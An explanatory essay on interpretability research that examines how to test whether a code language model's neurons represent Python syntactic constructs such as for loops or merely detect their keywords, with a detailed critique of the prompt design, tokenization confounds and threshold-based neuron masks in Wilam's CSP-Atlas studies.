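# Concept or keyword: testing whether a code language model represents a syntactic construct

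## What it means to respond to a construct rather than its keyword

A code language model is a neural network that has learned from large amounts of source code to predict how a piece of program text continues. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, and some of them try to work out how the numbers a code model computes correspond to the program's syntax. The grammar of a programming language defines its syntactic constructs, such as the for loop and the import statement. Many Python constructs open with a reserved word, or keyword, and a human reader can usually identify the construct from that word alone. A model could often do the same. So when some part of a model becomes active on for loops, it may be responding to the loop or only to the word "for".

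Take a short example:

```python
for name in names:
    print(name)
```

The loop goes through a collection called `names`, assigns each member in turn to the variable `name`, and runs the indented line once per member. Here, a model "responds" to loops like this one if some number inside it reliably rises when it processes them. That number may track the construct, which consists of a variable, a collection to go through, and a body to repeat, or it may track the three letters `for`. Wilam (2026) calls these alternatives "concept representation versus token detection" in *CSP-Atlas*.

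### Why correct code settles nothing

After the line `for name in names:` a competent model continues with an indented line that probably contains `name`. A model that represents loops would do this because a loop needs a body, and the body normally uses the loop variable. But a model that has learned only text patterns would do it too. In nearly every loop, "for" is followed by a name, `in`, usually another name, and a colon. The next line is indented and tends to contain the name that followed "for".

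Collecting more correct completions of ordinary loops doesn't help us tell whether a model responds to the construct or only to its keyword. Evidence favors one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under that hypothesis, and we would expect the same completions under both.

Inspecting the model's internals raises the same difficulty. Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting the internals of language models, describes a transformer trained only on Python code, in which one unit has its strongest positive activations on the keyword `for`. If the examples come from ordinary code, most of those keywords appear in real loops or in closely related expressions. The examples that activate the unit most strongly would therefore look much the same whether it detects loops or only the word.

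What would help is an input with one of the two ingredients missing. There are four possible combinations:

| What the input contains | Example | If the model responds to the construct | If the model responds to the keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword and construct | `for x in items: print(x)` | response | response |
| Keyword only | `msg = "wait for results"` | no response | response |
| Construct only | `each x in items: print(x)` (in a Python dialect with `each` in place of `for`) | response | no response |
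| Neither | `total = price + tax` | no response | no response |

The explanations predict different responses only for lines that contain the keyword without the construct or the construct without the keyword. Keyword-only lines are easy to write in real Python. Construct-only lines are impossible in standard Python because every for loop needs "for", so the example in the table is a syntax error unless someone changes the grammar. A while loop such as `while items: print(items.pop())` is not an adequate substitute. It also repeats an action, but it is a different construct, so a response to it would be evidence about repetition in general and would not show whether the model represents the for loop itself.

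The row with neither the construct nor its keyword is needed because a number that also rises on `total = price + tax` is probably responding to Python code of any kind.

A real model is also likely to be less tidy than the table. Some of its parts may respond to the keyword and others to the construct, so a sensible answer may be the proportion that do each. A part could also respond to "for" only when no quotation mark precedes it. Like a loop detector, it would not respond to the string in the table, but it would carry no information about loop variables or bodies. The keyword-only row can therefore rule out a pure word detector, but it can't by itself establish that the model represents the loop.

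### Using a word and mentioning it

This mostly fits the distinction philosophers of language draw between using a word and mentioning it. "Bridges cross rivers" uses the word "bridges" to talk about bridges, whereas "'Bridges' has seven letters" mentions the word itself. A Python program can also use or mention a keyword. The loop above uses `for`, and the line `keywords = ["for", "while"]`, which might come from a text editor that colours keywords, mentions it.

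The fit isn't perfect, and the exceptions matter when designing a test. In `msg = "wait for results"`, `for` is an ordinary English preposition in a phrase that the program handles as data, so the string doesn't mention the Python keyword. In `format_name = "csv"`, the letters f-o-r are only the start of a longer word. In `[x * 2 for x in items]`, which builds a list of doubled values, `for` is a working keyword, but it belongs to a different construct, the list comprehension.

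None of these lines contains a for loop, so they all count as keyword-only when testing for that construct, but they are not equally informative. A string or a comment differs from a loop in obvious ways, such as the quotation mark or the hash sign. A comprehension has a loop variable and a collection, just as a loop does, so a response to it could come from the keyword or from the structure the two constructs share.

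### How Python decides which construct is present

None of this is ambiguous for Python itself. As the *Lexical analysis* chapter of the Python documentation explains, the lexical analyser, or lexer, first breaks the file into a stream of small units. The parser then reads that stream and works out the structure.

The lexer already filters out most false appearances of "for". It turns `msg = "wait for results"` into a name, an equals sign and a single string, so the parser does not receive "for" as a separate token. It also turns `format_name` into one name and discards comments, which the syntax ignores, according to the Python documentation.

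From the units that remain, the parser's work yields an abstract syntax tree, or AST, in which each node stands for a construct and its branches stand for the parts. For the loop at the start of this section, the tree looks like this, with some detail left out:

```python
For(
    target=Name(id='name'),
    iter=Name(id='names'),
    body=[Expr(value=Call(func=Name(id='print'),
                          args=[Name(id='name')]))])
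```

In the grammar on the Python documentation's *ast* page, a `For` node has a target, an `iter` (the thing to loop over), a body, an optional `else` branch and an optional type comment. It has no field for the word "for", since the parser uses the keyword to identify the construct and doesn't keep it in the tree.

The string example becomes an `Assign` node whose value is a `Constant`. The comprehension becomes a `ListComp` node, which has its own target and `iter` but no body of statements. The keyword `for` appears in six node types in this grammar: the ordinary loop, its asynchronous variant, and four kinds of comprehension-like expression. Researchers can therefore check exactly whether the construct is present by parsing the snippet and looking for a `For` node. Studies of natural language often lack such an exact criterion.

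### What the model has to work with

A language model uses a tokenizer instead of a lexer and parser. The tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, typically short words and fragments of words, without regard to the grammar. These pieces are called tokens, but they differ from the tokens a lexer produces. In `"wait for results"`, the lexer keeps the whole string together, while the tokenizer will usually make "for" a separate token, perhaps with the preceding space attached. So "for" can enter the model in almost the same form whether it starts a loop or appears in a message to the user. If the model treats the two cases differently, the difference has to come from the surrounding text and what the model computes from it.

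The computation starts by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In the usual design, the transformer, a layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and an MLP block (for multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its result to it:

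new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is the running total at each position, and the MLP output is the vector that the MLP block adds to it. An activation is the value of any one number in these vectors on a particular input. The model in *CSP-Atlas* is small, with 8 layers, and its MLP output at each layer has 2,048 numbers per position. In practice, a claim that the model responds to for loops is a claim about the values that some of those numbers take.

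In models that generate text from left to right, attention gives each position information only from itself and earlier positions. When the model processes the token "for" in `for name in names:`, it therefore has no access to anything after that token. The activations there can still partly reflect the construct, since a "for" at the start of a statement means that a loop is coming, whereas an open bracket and an expression before it suggest a comprehension. But they cannot reflect this loop's variable, collection or body. Testing whether the model has put those parts together requires reading the activations at a position after them.

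### Where the question comes from

Earlier researchers mostly asked the more basic question of whether syntax can be read from a code model's activations at all. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property of the program from the activations alone. In *AST-Probe*, Weyssow, Sahraoui and colleagues (2022) aimed to recover whole syntax trees this way. In *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) examined seven models with several probing tasks. The two syntax tasks were to recover which parts of the code belong together in the tree and to label each token with its syntactic role. The models did well on both. Relations between tokens were easier to read in the shallow layers, and the roles of single tokens were easier to read in the deep ones.

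These results show that a good deal of syntactic information is present. They don't say how much of it comes from spelling. A probe that has to label the role of `for` in ordinary code can do very well just by recognising the word, because the word nearly fixes the answer. (Variable names are a harder case, since the same name can play many roles.)

An example from Ma and colleagues gives some idea of how much a token's spelling may affect its vector. They used it to criticise the assumption that tokens close together in the tree should also have vectors close together. In one small function, the variable `a` in an if condition is two steps in the tree from its neighbour `b` and four steps from another `a` in the return statement. But in CodeBERT, one of the seven models, the first `a` was closer to the other `a` (a distance of 65.78) than to `b` (85.45). This is weak evidence because it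 comes from a single function in a single model, but it is what one would expect if a token's vector depends strongly on its identity.

*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) raises the same ambiguity for attribution methods, which score how much each input token contributed to a prediction. Such a method may highlight `<` without showing whether the model treats it as a comparison, as a bracket around a type, or as a frequent pattern of characters. The ambiguity also applies to individual neurons. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) found neurons that respond selectively to one programming language, and concluded that lower layers mainly encode language-specific syntax. A neuron that responds selectively to Python could be responding to Python's grammar or to words like `def` and `elif`.

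Researchers have meanwhile moved on to reading activations during harder tasks. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) studied models that edit code and run tests over dozens of steps. They report that the residual stream linearly encodes properties of the program as it changes.

In May 2026, Wilam introduced a direct contrast between keyword and construct, using prompts built to separate the two across a whole inventory of constructs. Of the 43 Python node types in that study, 24 have a keyword suitable for the test. For each of these, Wilam generated valid Python snippets that contain the keyword in a string, a comment or a longer name but not the construct, and compared them with snippets that do contain the construct. In July, *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) extended the method to Rust and to two larger models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B.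 Both studies report activity that occurs with constructs but not with the bare keyword, though the amount varies widely between constructs.

Both are preprints by a single author, and the second reuses the first one's method, so it is not an independent check. No independent replication or published response appears to exist as of October 2026, but a replication would be feasible. In *Atlas2x2*, Wilam has released the code and stored measurements for the July study, with 39 automated tests that recompute the reported figures. These tests check the arithmetic on the stored data but not the prompts or the measurements. Checking those would require running the models again, which took Wilam about 24 hours of computing on a single A100 graphics processor.

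## Writing prompts in which keyword and construct come apart

A divergence test needs two sets of prompts for each construct: concept prompts, which contain the construct, and checker prompts, which contain the keyword without the construct. If the sets differ in another way, such as length or the number of quotation marks, that difference could explain the activations just as well as the construct could. Most of the work is therefore in matching the two sets in other respects.

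### Concept prompts

In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam combined 43 types of construct with 63 Python builtins. Builtins are functions, types and exceptions such as `range`, `list` and `ValueError`, which a program can use without importing them. A script wrote 50 snippets for each pairing with the help of two functions from Python's `ast` module: `ast.parse()` turns source code into a syntax tree, and `ast.unparse()` turns a tree back into source code. Snippets made this way are valid Python, and the tree confirms that the target construct is present. For the for loop and `range`, one might look like this:

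```python
def settle_accounts(ledger):
    for invoice in range(12):
        ledger.append(invoice)
```

The 50 snippets for a pairing take their variable names from finance, biology, gaming, physics or e-commerce. About 40% have the construct at the top level of the file, about 30% inside a function and about 30% inside a method of a class. Some also have unrelated code before or after the construct. If a neuron is active on all 50 snippets, it can't be responding to the word "invoice" or to the surrounding function, because many of the snippets have neither. It could still be responding to anything they all share, including the word `for`.

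Wilam also discarded snippets with a very high loss, meaning the model had assigned low probabilities to their tokens, and kept the best 50 per pairing. This removes strange code but biases the concept set towards text the model predicts well. Wilam describes no such filter for the checker prompts, so the two sets may differ in predictability as well as syntax.

Wilam gives the number of pairings as 43 × 63 = 1,276, but 43 × 63 is 2,709. The figure of 1,276 fits the reported total of 63,800 prompts, so more than half of the possible pairings appear to be missing. That leaves an average of about 30 builtins per construct instead of 63, and Wilam doesn't explain which ones were dropped. The method later keeps only the neurons that are active for a construct with every builtin it was paired with, so the filter is less strict for constructs paired with fewer builtins.

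### Checker prompts

For each construct or builtin with a usable keyword, Wilam generated 50 checker prompts. There are 58 of these: 24 constructs and 34 builtins, whose names play the part of the keyword. The prompts fall into five categories, shown here with Wilam's examples for `break`:

| Where the word appears | Example | What Python's lexer makes of it |
|---|---|---|
| In a string | `msg = "for break results"` | part of a string |
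| In a comment | `x = 42 # break` | nothing, since it drops comments |
| In an identifier | `breakdown_count = 5` | part of a name |
| As a dictionary key | `{"break": True}` | part of a string |
| In a printed string | `print("break time")` | part of a string |

Three of the five categories are strings, so a neuron that stops activating inside quotation marks would pass most of the test.

Every checker prompt had to be valid Python, have a syntax tree without the target construct, and contain the keyword as a token when split by the model's tokenizer. Python's parser can check the first two conditions, but the third is harder to get right.

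### The keyword has to arrive as the same token

Python's lexer reads `breakdown_count` as a single identifier, without treating "break" as a keyword, because it takes the longest string that forms a legal token, according to the Python documentation. A model's tokenizer might split the same text into "break", "down" and "_count", or into "breakdown" and "_count". With the second split, the model never receives the token "break", so the prompt can't test how the model treats it.

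A leading space causes the same kind of trouble. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so "break" and " break" are separate vocabulary entries with different starting vectors. In Wilam's examples, the word follows a space in the string and the comment, follows a quotation mark in the dictionary key and the printed string, and has nothing before it in the identifier. A real `break` usually follows a line's indentation. These occurrences could easily be two different tokens, and Wilam's description of the third condition does not specify whether both count as the keyword.

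Tokenizers can merge punctuation too. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the kind of sparse model Wilam studied, describes tokens that combine an opening parenthesis with the quotation mark after it. Python's lexer treats the parenthesis as one unit and the quotation mark as part of the next.

In *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) measured how such accidents affected nine models that fixed, summarised and translated code. The researchers applied 24 rewrite rules that change the tokens but not what the program does, such as adding a space after a dot or changing `snake_case` names to `camelCase`. In one example, the tokenizer split `.factorial` into ".factor" and "ial". With a space after the dot, it produced "." and " factorial", and the model's translation of the program went from wrong to right. Among the inputs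 that a rule changed, the answer switched between right and wrong about 9% of the time on average for the naming rules and about 8% for the spacing rules. The nine models include instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the two larger models in Wilam's July study.

Li and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's internal vectors for each changed stretch of code before and after the rewrite. They used cosine similarity, which is near 1 when two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was almost 0 at the input, rose in the middle layers, and fell again at the last one. For two of the spacing rules, it stayed low in the middle layers too. So two pieces of code that Python treats as identical can have nearly unrelated vectors in a model's early layers, and occasionally in later ones. A neuron that is active on "for" in a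 loop but not on " for" in a string may therefore be responding only to whether there is a leading space.

A stricter version of Wilam's third condition would deal with this. It would keep a prompt only if the token covering the keyword has the same ID as the one in the paired concept prompt. The check has to be repeated for every model. Li and colleagues found that even models from the same family often share less than half of their vocabulary, and Wilam notes that the sparse model's tokenizer splits text differently from those of CodeLlama and StarCoder.

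### From lexing to parsing

Even if the tokens match, a lexer can tell all five of Wilam's categories from real keywords without parsing. A model could do the same without representing anything about loops.

We shouldn't assume that models can even keep comments and code apart, though. Gao and colleagues studied how a sparse model decides whether to close a list with one square bracket or two, and found that it roughly averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. They therefore put unmatched open brackets in a comment before an unnested list, and the model wrongly predicted a double closing bracket. At least for brackets, then, the model does not keep code separate from comments, which Python ignores. According to the model card, OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, the released weights are the ones behind the bracket-counting results. Wilam appears to have used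 the same release.

A prompt can also get harder without needing a parser. Consider a docstring, a string that documents a function:

```python
def report(rows):
    """Same effect as:
    for row in rows:
        print(row)
    """
```

The two lines in the middle match a real loop character for character. Only the triple quotation mark above them shows that they are text, and adding lines in between moves it further away. Wilam lists docstrings, f-strings and type annotations among the contexts that the five categories leave out. An f-string can contain live code between braces, so a single line can mix code and text. Annotations such as `count: int` matter mostly for builtins, whose names often appear in them.

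The next step up is to keep the keyword live but give it another job. Now the lexer produces the same unit in both cases, and only the parser can tell them apart:

| Keyword | The construct under test | The keyword in another role |
|---|---|---|
| `for` | `for x in xs: f(x)` | `[f(x) for x in xs]` |
| `if` | `if ready: go()` | `go() if ready else wait()` |
| `from` | `from math import pi` | `yield from readings` |
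| `match` | `match reply:` and then `case` lines | `match = find(reply)` |
| `type` | `type Pair = tuple[int, int]` | `type = "invoice"` |

The first pair is close because a comprehension's `for` clause consists of `for`, a target, `in` and the object to iterate over, in the same order as the head of a loop, according to the grammar in the Python documentation's *Expressions*. The same chapter gives `if` a second role, as a filter inside a comprehension. *The Python Language Reference* also classes the conditional expression in the table as an expression, and Python's parser gives it a different node (`IfExp`) from the `if` statement (`If`). `yield from`, which passes on the values of another collection one at a time, is legal only inside a function, so that prompt needs an enclosing `def`.

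All of these prompts would meet Wilam's three conditions if the tokenizer splits them suitably, so someone repeating the study could add them without changing its rules.

Many keywords, including `break`, `continue`, `pass`, `assert`, `while` and `return`, occur in only one kind of statement each. No live checker prompt exists for them, so the test can only use strings, comments and names. The first four are among the six constructs that Wilam calls modular, meaning that each is complete in one statement with no nested body. The other two, `Import` and `ImportFrom`, can each serve as the checker for the other, because `import math` and `from math import pi` both contain `import` but produce different nodes.

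### Soft keywords

`match` and `type` are harder still, because they aren't reserved. Python's lexer puts names and keywords in the same category, but the spelling of a word like `for` is enough to identify it as a keyword, since no variable can have that name. `match`, `case`, `type` and the underscore are soft keywords, which act as keywords in certain statements and as ordinary names everywhere else. According to the Python documentation, this distinction is made "at the parser level, not when tokenizing".

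In Python, the line `match (reply)` calls a function named `match` if it ends there. If a colon and some `case` lines follow, it opens a match statement, which compares a value with a series of patterns. The two programs are the same up to the colon, so in a model that reads from left to right, the activations can differ only at the colon or later. This is about as clean a contrast as Python allows, because the word, its token and everything before it stay the same.

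The drawback is that soft keywords are recent. The `match` statement arrived in Python 3.10 and the `type` statement in 3.12, so older code contains `match` and `type` only as names. A model that fails to separate the two uses may have been trained on too few examples of the newer one. Python 3.15 adds another soft keyword, `lazy`, for imports that load a module on demand, according to the Python documentation's *What's new in Python 3.15*. For a model trained before that syntax existed, `lazy` could serve as a negative control. A response that seemed specific to lazy imports would suggest a problem with the prompts.

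### A matched set for the for loop

Large, varied sets of prompts can show that a response is general, but they are worse at showing what caused it, because a loop inside a class method differs from `x = 42 # for` in dozens of ways. Generating the concept prompts with `ast.unparse()` adds a few more differences. A syntax tree stores no comments, so these prompts can contain comments only if the padding adds them. The function also normally writes strings with single quotation marks, whereas Wilam's printed checker examples use double ones. A model may well detect that difference, because Gao and colleagues found one neuron in a related sparse model that detects opening quotation marks and another that distinguishes single from double.

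The alternative is to write a few prompts that differ as little as possible. Gao and colleagues did this for the 20 small tasks they tested their models on. In one, the model has to close a string, and the prompts differ only in whether the opening quotation mark is single or double. In another, it has to follow a variable with either `.add` or `+=`, and the prompts differ only in the line that initializes the variable.

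No one-token change turns a for loop into a comprehension. But one can build both from the same pieces. Here is a frame with a loop in it:

```python
def f(rows, table):
    for x in rows: y = table["x"]
    print(y)
```

The other prompts in the set keep the first and last lines and replace the middle one:

| Middle line | What `for` is doing | Relevant node |
|---|---|---|
| `for x in rows: y = table["x"]` | opening a loop | `For` |
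| `y: table = ["x" for x in rows]` | building a list | `ListComp` |
| `y: table = ["x for x in rows"]` | nothing, it is text | `Constant` |
| `y: table = ["x per x in rows"]` | absent | `Constant` |

The first three lines contain exactly the same words and punctuation marks in different arrangements. The comprehension and the string differ only in where the second quotation mark stands. All four prompts end in `print(y)`, so they have the same final token, which matters because Wilam records activations only there. (A construct-only line is still impossible in standard Python.)

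The code is indented so that `for` becomes the same token in every prompt. At the start of a file, `for` would have no space before it. Inside a function, many tokenizers attach the last space of the indentation to the word, which gives " for" in the loop as well as in the other lines. This still needs checking for the tokenizer in use, as does the length of each prompt. If the tokenizer merges `"]` into one token, the comprehension will be one token longer than the other prompts, because its quotation mark and bracket are not adjacent. A function name that is one token longer in the other prompts makes the lengths equal.

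A neuron that is active on the first three lines and silent on the fourth is probably responding to the word. If a neuron is active only on the loop and the comprehension, it could be responding to `for` as live code, or to the loop variable and collection that both lines contain, and we can't tell which from this set. A neuron active only on the loop is a candidate for representing the construct.

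It is only a candidate because a simpler rule fits the same result: `for` is the first word on its line. In most Python code that rule picks out loops very well. It fails when a programmer spreads a comprehension over several lines, which Python permits inside brackets:

```python
y = [
    x
    for x in rows
]
```

Here `for` follows a line break and some indentation, just as it does in a loop, but the open bracket two lines earlier rules out a loop. It would be worth varying the distance between the bracket and `for`. Gao and colleagues found that the bracket-counting model's signal for nesting depth weakens as the text gets longer, and that the model closed nested lists incorrectly once they were long enough. A loop-like response to a long comprehension might therefore mean that the model no longer represents the open bracket, even if it handles short comprehensions correctly.

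A feature that seems to detect a construct may instead track whether the line will end in a colon. In one of their models, Gao and colleagues found a channel (one dimension of the residual stream) with strongly negative values throughout lines that begin with `if`, `while` or `except`. In a test that compared if statements only with conditional expressions, such a channel would look like a detector of if statements. Adding lines that open other kinds of block, such as `while` lines in a test of for loops, would reveal the error.

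Matching prompts closely can make some of them less natural than others. In the set above, the loop never uses its variable and `table` is an odd type annotation, so the model's loss will probably differ between the lines. The position of `for` also differs, since it has to come first in a loop and can't come first in a comprehension. I would use both kinds of prompt, the large sets to test how general a response is and the matched ones to rule out particular explanations.

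### Constructs the test leaves out

Of the 43 construct types in *CSP-Atlas*, 19 have no distinctive keyword. They include assignments, function calls, comparisons, arithmetic operations, dictionaries and list comprehensions. Wilam concludes that the token confound does not apply to them and that the neurons active on them must reflect the construct. This does not seem to follow, because an assignment still has an equals sign, and a neuron could respond to the sign alone.

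Some of these constructs could have their own checker prompts. An equals sign also appears in `f(size=3)`, where it passes an argument to a function by name. Curly braces enclose both sets and dictionaries, and according to the Python documentation, the colons between keys and values distinguish the two, so `{1, 2}` can serve as a checker for `{1: 2}`. List comprehensions even contain a live `for`, which also appears in loops. The confound is untested for these constructs, so it may still be present. The July study is more careful about this. Wilam leaves such constructs out of it, arguing that without a keyword there is nothing to contrast.

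That study also excludes the symbols Rust uses for ownership, its system of rules about which part of a program may use a piece of memory. In Rust, `&` borrows a value, `*` follows a reference to its value, and `'` marks how long a reference stays valid. Wilam regards these symbols as inseparable from their constructs. But `&` is also Rust's bitwise "and", `*` is also multiplication, and `'` also encloses single characters, as in `'a'`. All three can appear in strings and comments too. They look testable by the study's own criterion, which is that the token can also occur outside its structural role.

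Wilam still reports results for these operators. Almost none of the neurons active on them are specific to the construct, which the paper counts as a sign that the method works properly. But if symbol and construct really were inseparable, the method would give a result near zero whether or not the model represents ownership, so this result is a weak check on the method.

A few constructs can't be tested this way for a more basic reason: they have no fixed text. When a line consists of an expression by itself, such as `total` or `3 + 4`, Python's parser wraps it in a node called `Expr`. No word or symbol marks that node, so there is no keyword to put in a string or a comment.

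## Recording activations and comparing the two sets of prompts

In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam passes each prompt through the model once, without generating any text, and records each layer's MLP output at the last token. A "neuron" here is one of the numbers in that output. With 8 layers of 2,048 neurons, each prompt gives 16,384 numbers, and the concept prompts together give about a billion. To make these manageable, Wilam turns them into sets of neurons, called masks, and compares the mask for a construct with the mask for its keyword.

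### From activations to masks

The procedure works on one layer at a time:

1. Choose a threshold ε. A neuron counts as active on a prompt if its absolute value there exceeds ε.
2. Take the 50 variations for one context, such as for loops that use `range`. Keep the neurons that are active on at least C per cent of them. If C is 80, a neuron has to be active on at least 40 of the 50.
3. Do the same for every other context and keep only the neurons that passed in all of them. This intersection is the universal mask, A.
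4. Apply the first two steps to the 50 checker prompts for the same keyword. The result is the checker mask, B.

The third step removes neurons that respond to `range` rather than to the loop, because they stop responding when the loop uses `list` or `dict` instead. It does not remove neurons that are active on all Python code.

The two masks then divide the neurons into three groups. Concept-only neurons are in A but not in B, written A \ B. Shared neurons are in both, written A ∩ B. Token-only neurons are in B but not in A, written B \ A. The main measurement is the share of the universal mask that is concept-only:

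concept fraction = |A \ B| / |A|

The vertical bars stand for the number of neurons in a set. Wilam computes this fraction for each construct at each layer, using all nine combinations of ε (0.001, 0.1 or 0.5) and C (20, 50 or 80).

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has ten neurons and we test for loops in three contexts. The values below are invented. To keep the example small, we assume that all the variations in a column give about the same value, so C makes no difference.

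| Neuron | Loop with `range` | Loop with `list` | Loop with `dict` | Checker prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 9 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ε at 0.1, neuron 6 is active only when the loop uses `range`, so the intersection removes it. Neuron 9 never reaches the threshold. That leaves neurons 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 in A. The checker mask B contains 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8. Only neurons 1 and 5 are in A but not in B, so the concept fraction is 2/6, or 33%.

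Moving ε changes the result:

| ε | Universal mask A | Checker mask B | Concept-only | Concept fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 | 5, 9 | 2/7 = 29% |
| 0.1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 | 1, 5 | 2/6 = 33% |
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 7, 8 | 1, 2 | 2/4 = 50% |

There are two concept-only neurons at every threshold, but no neuron is concept-only at all three. The fraction rises only because A gets smaller. Wilam reports that the ranking of constructs by concept fraction is stable across the nine settings, and treats this as a sign that the result isn't an artifact of the threshold. But as the example shows, the fractions can stay similar while the concept-only neurons change. A more direct check would be to count how many concept-only neurons keep that label when ε changes.

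The rule uses absolute values, so it also wrongly counts neuron 3 as shared. That neuron is strongly positive on every loop and strongly negative on the checker prompts, so it separates the two sets about as well as any neuron could. Real models contain neurons like this. In the sparse model where Gao and colleagues traced how strings get closed, the neuron that distinguishes double from single quotation marks is positive on double ones and negative on single ones.

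### How C affects the label

C filters out noise, but it also affects which neurons count as concept-only. Despite the name, a concept-only neuron can be active on some of the checker prompts, as long as it is active on fewer than C per cent of them.

Suppose the 50 checker prompts are divided equally among the five categories, three of which place the keyword in a string. A neuron that is active on every string, but on no comments or variable names, is active on 60% of the checker prompts, so it enters B when C is 50 but not when C is 80. If it is also active on loops, it counts as concept-only at the stricter setting of 80, even though it is active every time "for" appears in a string.

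This may partly explain why Wilam's figures depend so much on C at the lowest threshold. With ε at 0.001, the average concept fraction for constructs was 1.6% when C was 20, 3.4% when it was 50, and 8.3% when it was 80. C made almost no difference at the two higher thresholds, where the average stayed near 8.5% with ε at 0.1 and near 9.9% with ε at 0.5.

A simple remedy is to build a separate checker mask for each category and exclude any neuron in any of the five masks from the concept-only set.

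### What on/off coding discards

Dividing neurons into active and inactive ones makes sense in the sparse model because Gao and colleagues generally kept only the largest quarter of the values at each point in the network, by absolute size, and set the rest to exactly zero. That leaves at most 512 nonzero numbers in each MLP output. However, whether a neuron is set to zero also depends on the values of the other neurons. A neuron can drop to zero on a checker prompt because others became larger, even if its own value before the cut was the same as on a loop prompt.

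The Qwen and DeepSeek models in the July study are dense, so they have no such built-in zeros. Wilam found that the masks were "trivially full" with ε at 0.001 and that the concept fractions were near zero with ε at 0.1. Structure appeared at 0.5, so Wilam used that value for the rest of the study. Choosing a threshold because a signal appears there makes the size of the signal hard to interpret. Choosing ε on half of the constructs and reporting the results for the other half would have been safer.

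Using a fixed threshold also assumes that activations are on the same scale in every layer. In Qwen's late layers, the universal masks for constructs such as `break` and `import` contain nearly every neuron, which Wilam calls saturation. If A contains all N neurons, the concept fraction is 1 − |B|/N, which depends only on how many neurons pass the threshold on checker prompts. Anything that makes activations smaller on those prompts would then raise the fraction, even if it is unrelated to syntax.

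C has no effect in the dense models, because every neuron that passes ε is active on all variations. Wilam concludes that the selected neurons are stable detectors of the concept. I find this pattern surprising, because activations in a dense model vary continuously, and we would expect some neurons to be above 0.5 on some variations and below it on others. Neurons with large activations on any input would produce the same pattern. A histogram of the raw values would help determine which explanation is correct.

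A tiny difference in activation can also change a neuron's class if it crosses the cutoff. With ε at 0.5, a neuron with an activation of 0.51 on loops and 0.49 on checker prompts is concept-only. A neuron with activations of 3.0 and 0.6 is shared, even though it distinguishes the two sets far better.

Gao and colleagues tested on/off coding more carefully in their own models. They gave each node its own cutoff and its own "off" and "on" values, then measured how well the model still did its task. This often worked, though the results were noisy. Two values did not seem to be enough for some nodes. For example, one node in the bracket-counting task has three meaningful levels, for positions outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. A single cutoff would give at least two of those levels the same value.

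The masks also miss weaker signals spread over many neurons. Wilam trained probes to tell concept prompts from checker prompts using Qwen's activations, and the probes were at least 97.6% accurate at every layer, even for constructs with few concept-only neurons. The difference they detect may not be syntactic, though, because a probe can use any difference between the two sets of prompts.

One way to avoid thresholds is to measure, for each neuron, how often a randomly chosen concept prompt gives a higher value than a randomly chosen checker prompt. A result near 50% means the neuron doesn't separate the sets, and one near 0% or 100% means it separates them almost perfectly. Neuron 3 in the example would score 100%.

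### Which layers to record

It is best to record every layer, because the useful ones differ between models. In the sparse model, the concept fraction is close to zero at layer 1 and highest around layers 5 and 6, counting from 0. For Python, Wilam found the peak at about layer 19 of 28 in Qwen and at layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. But picking the best layer after looking at all of them favours layers that scored well by chance, so researchers should choose the layer using some of the prompts and test it on the rest.

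Information about the construct from an earlier layer can remain in the residual stream without any later MLP block adding it again, so the model may still represent the construct at a layer with a low concept fraction.

Information can also arrive through attention, which Wilam did not record. Gao and colleagues showed that in the bracket-counting model, which appears to be the one Wilam measured, an attention head in layer 2 computes the nesting depth and writes it to the residual stream. Recording the residual stream as well would capture this signal, which MLP outputs alone would miss at its source.

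### Which token to read

Wilam uses only the last token's activations because attention gives that position access to the whole snippet. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of whether probes can detect errors that a model's confidence does not reveal, calls this the standard choice in work on probing. It also tries averaging over all tokens, in case deeper models spread the signal across positions.

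*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the last token with two ways of combining all the tokens, for properties of ordinary text such as sentiment and truthfulness. The last token separated the classes significantly better in 8 of 12 comparisons and was never significantly worse. This is decent evidence that a lot of information reaches the last position, but we can't tell from it what kind, since a misleading cue at the end of the text would also improve the separation.

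The activation at the last position also depends on which token is there. In Gao's string-closing model, for example, the quotation-mark neurons get their values from the current token in the first MLP block. Gao and colleagues gave their models a separate table for predictions that need only the latest token, but it clearly replaces only some of the token-dependent computation in the MLP blocks.

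This is a serious problem for `break`. A concept prompt could end like this:

```python
for row in range(12):
    break
```

The last token of the loop above is "break". Wilam's five checker examples for the same keyword end in a quotation mark, the word "break", the digit 5, a closing brace and a closing parenthesis. A neuron that responds only when the current token is "break" would be active on the loop, but on only about a fifth of the checker prompts, the comments. If enough of the concept prompts end in "break", this neuron enters A, stays out of B when C is 50 or 80, and counts as concept-only. It would be counted this way even though it detects only the word, which is what the checker prompts are supposed to expose. The same could happen with `continue` and `pass`.

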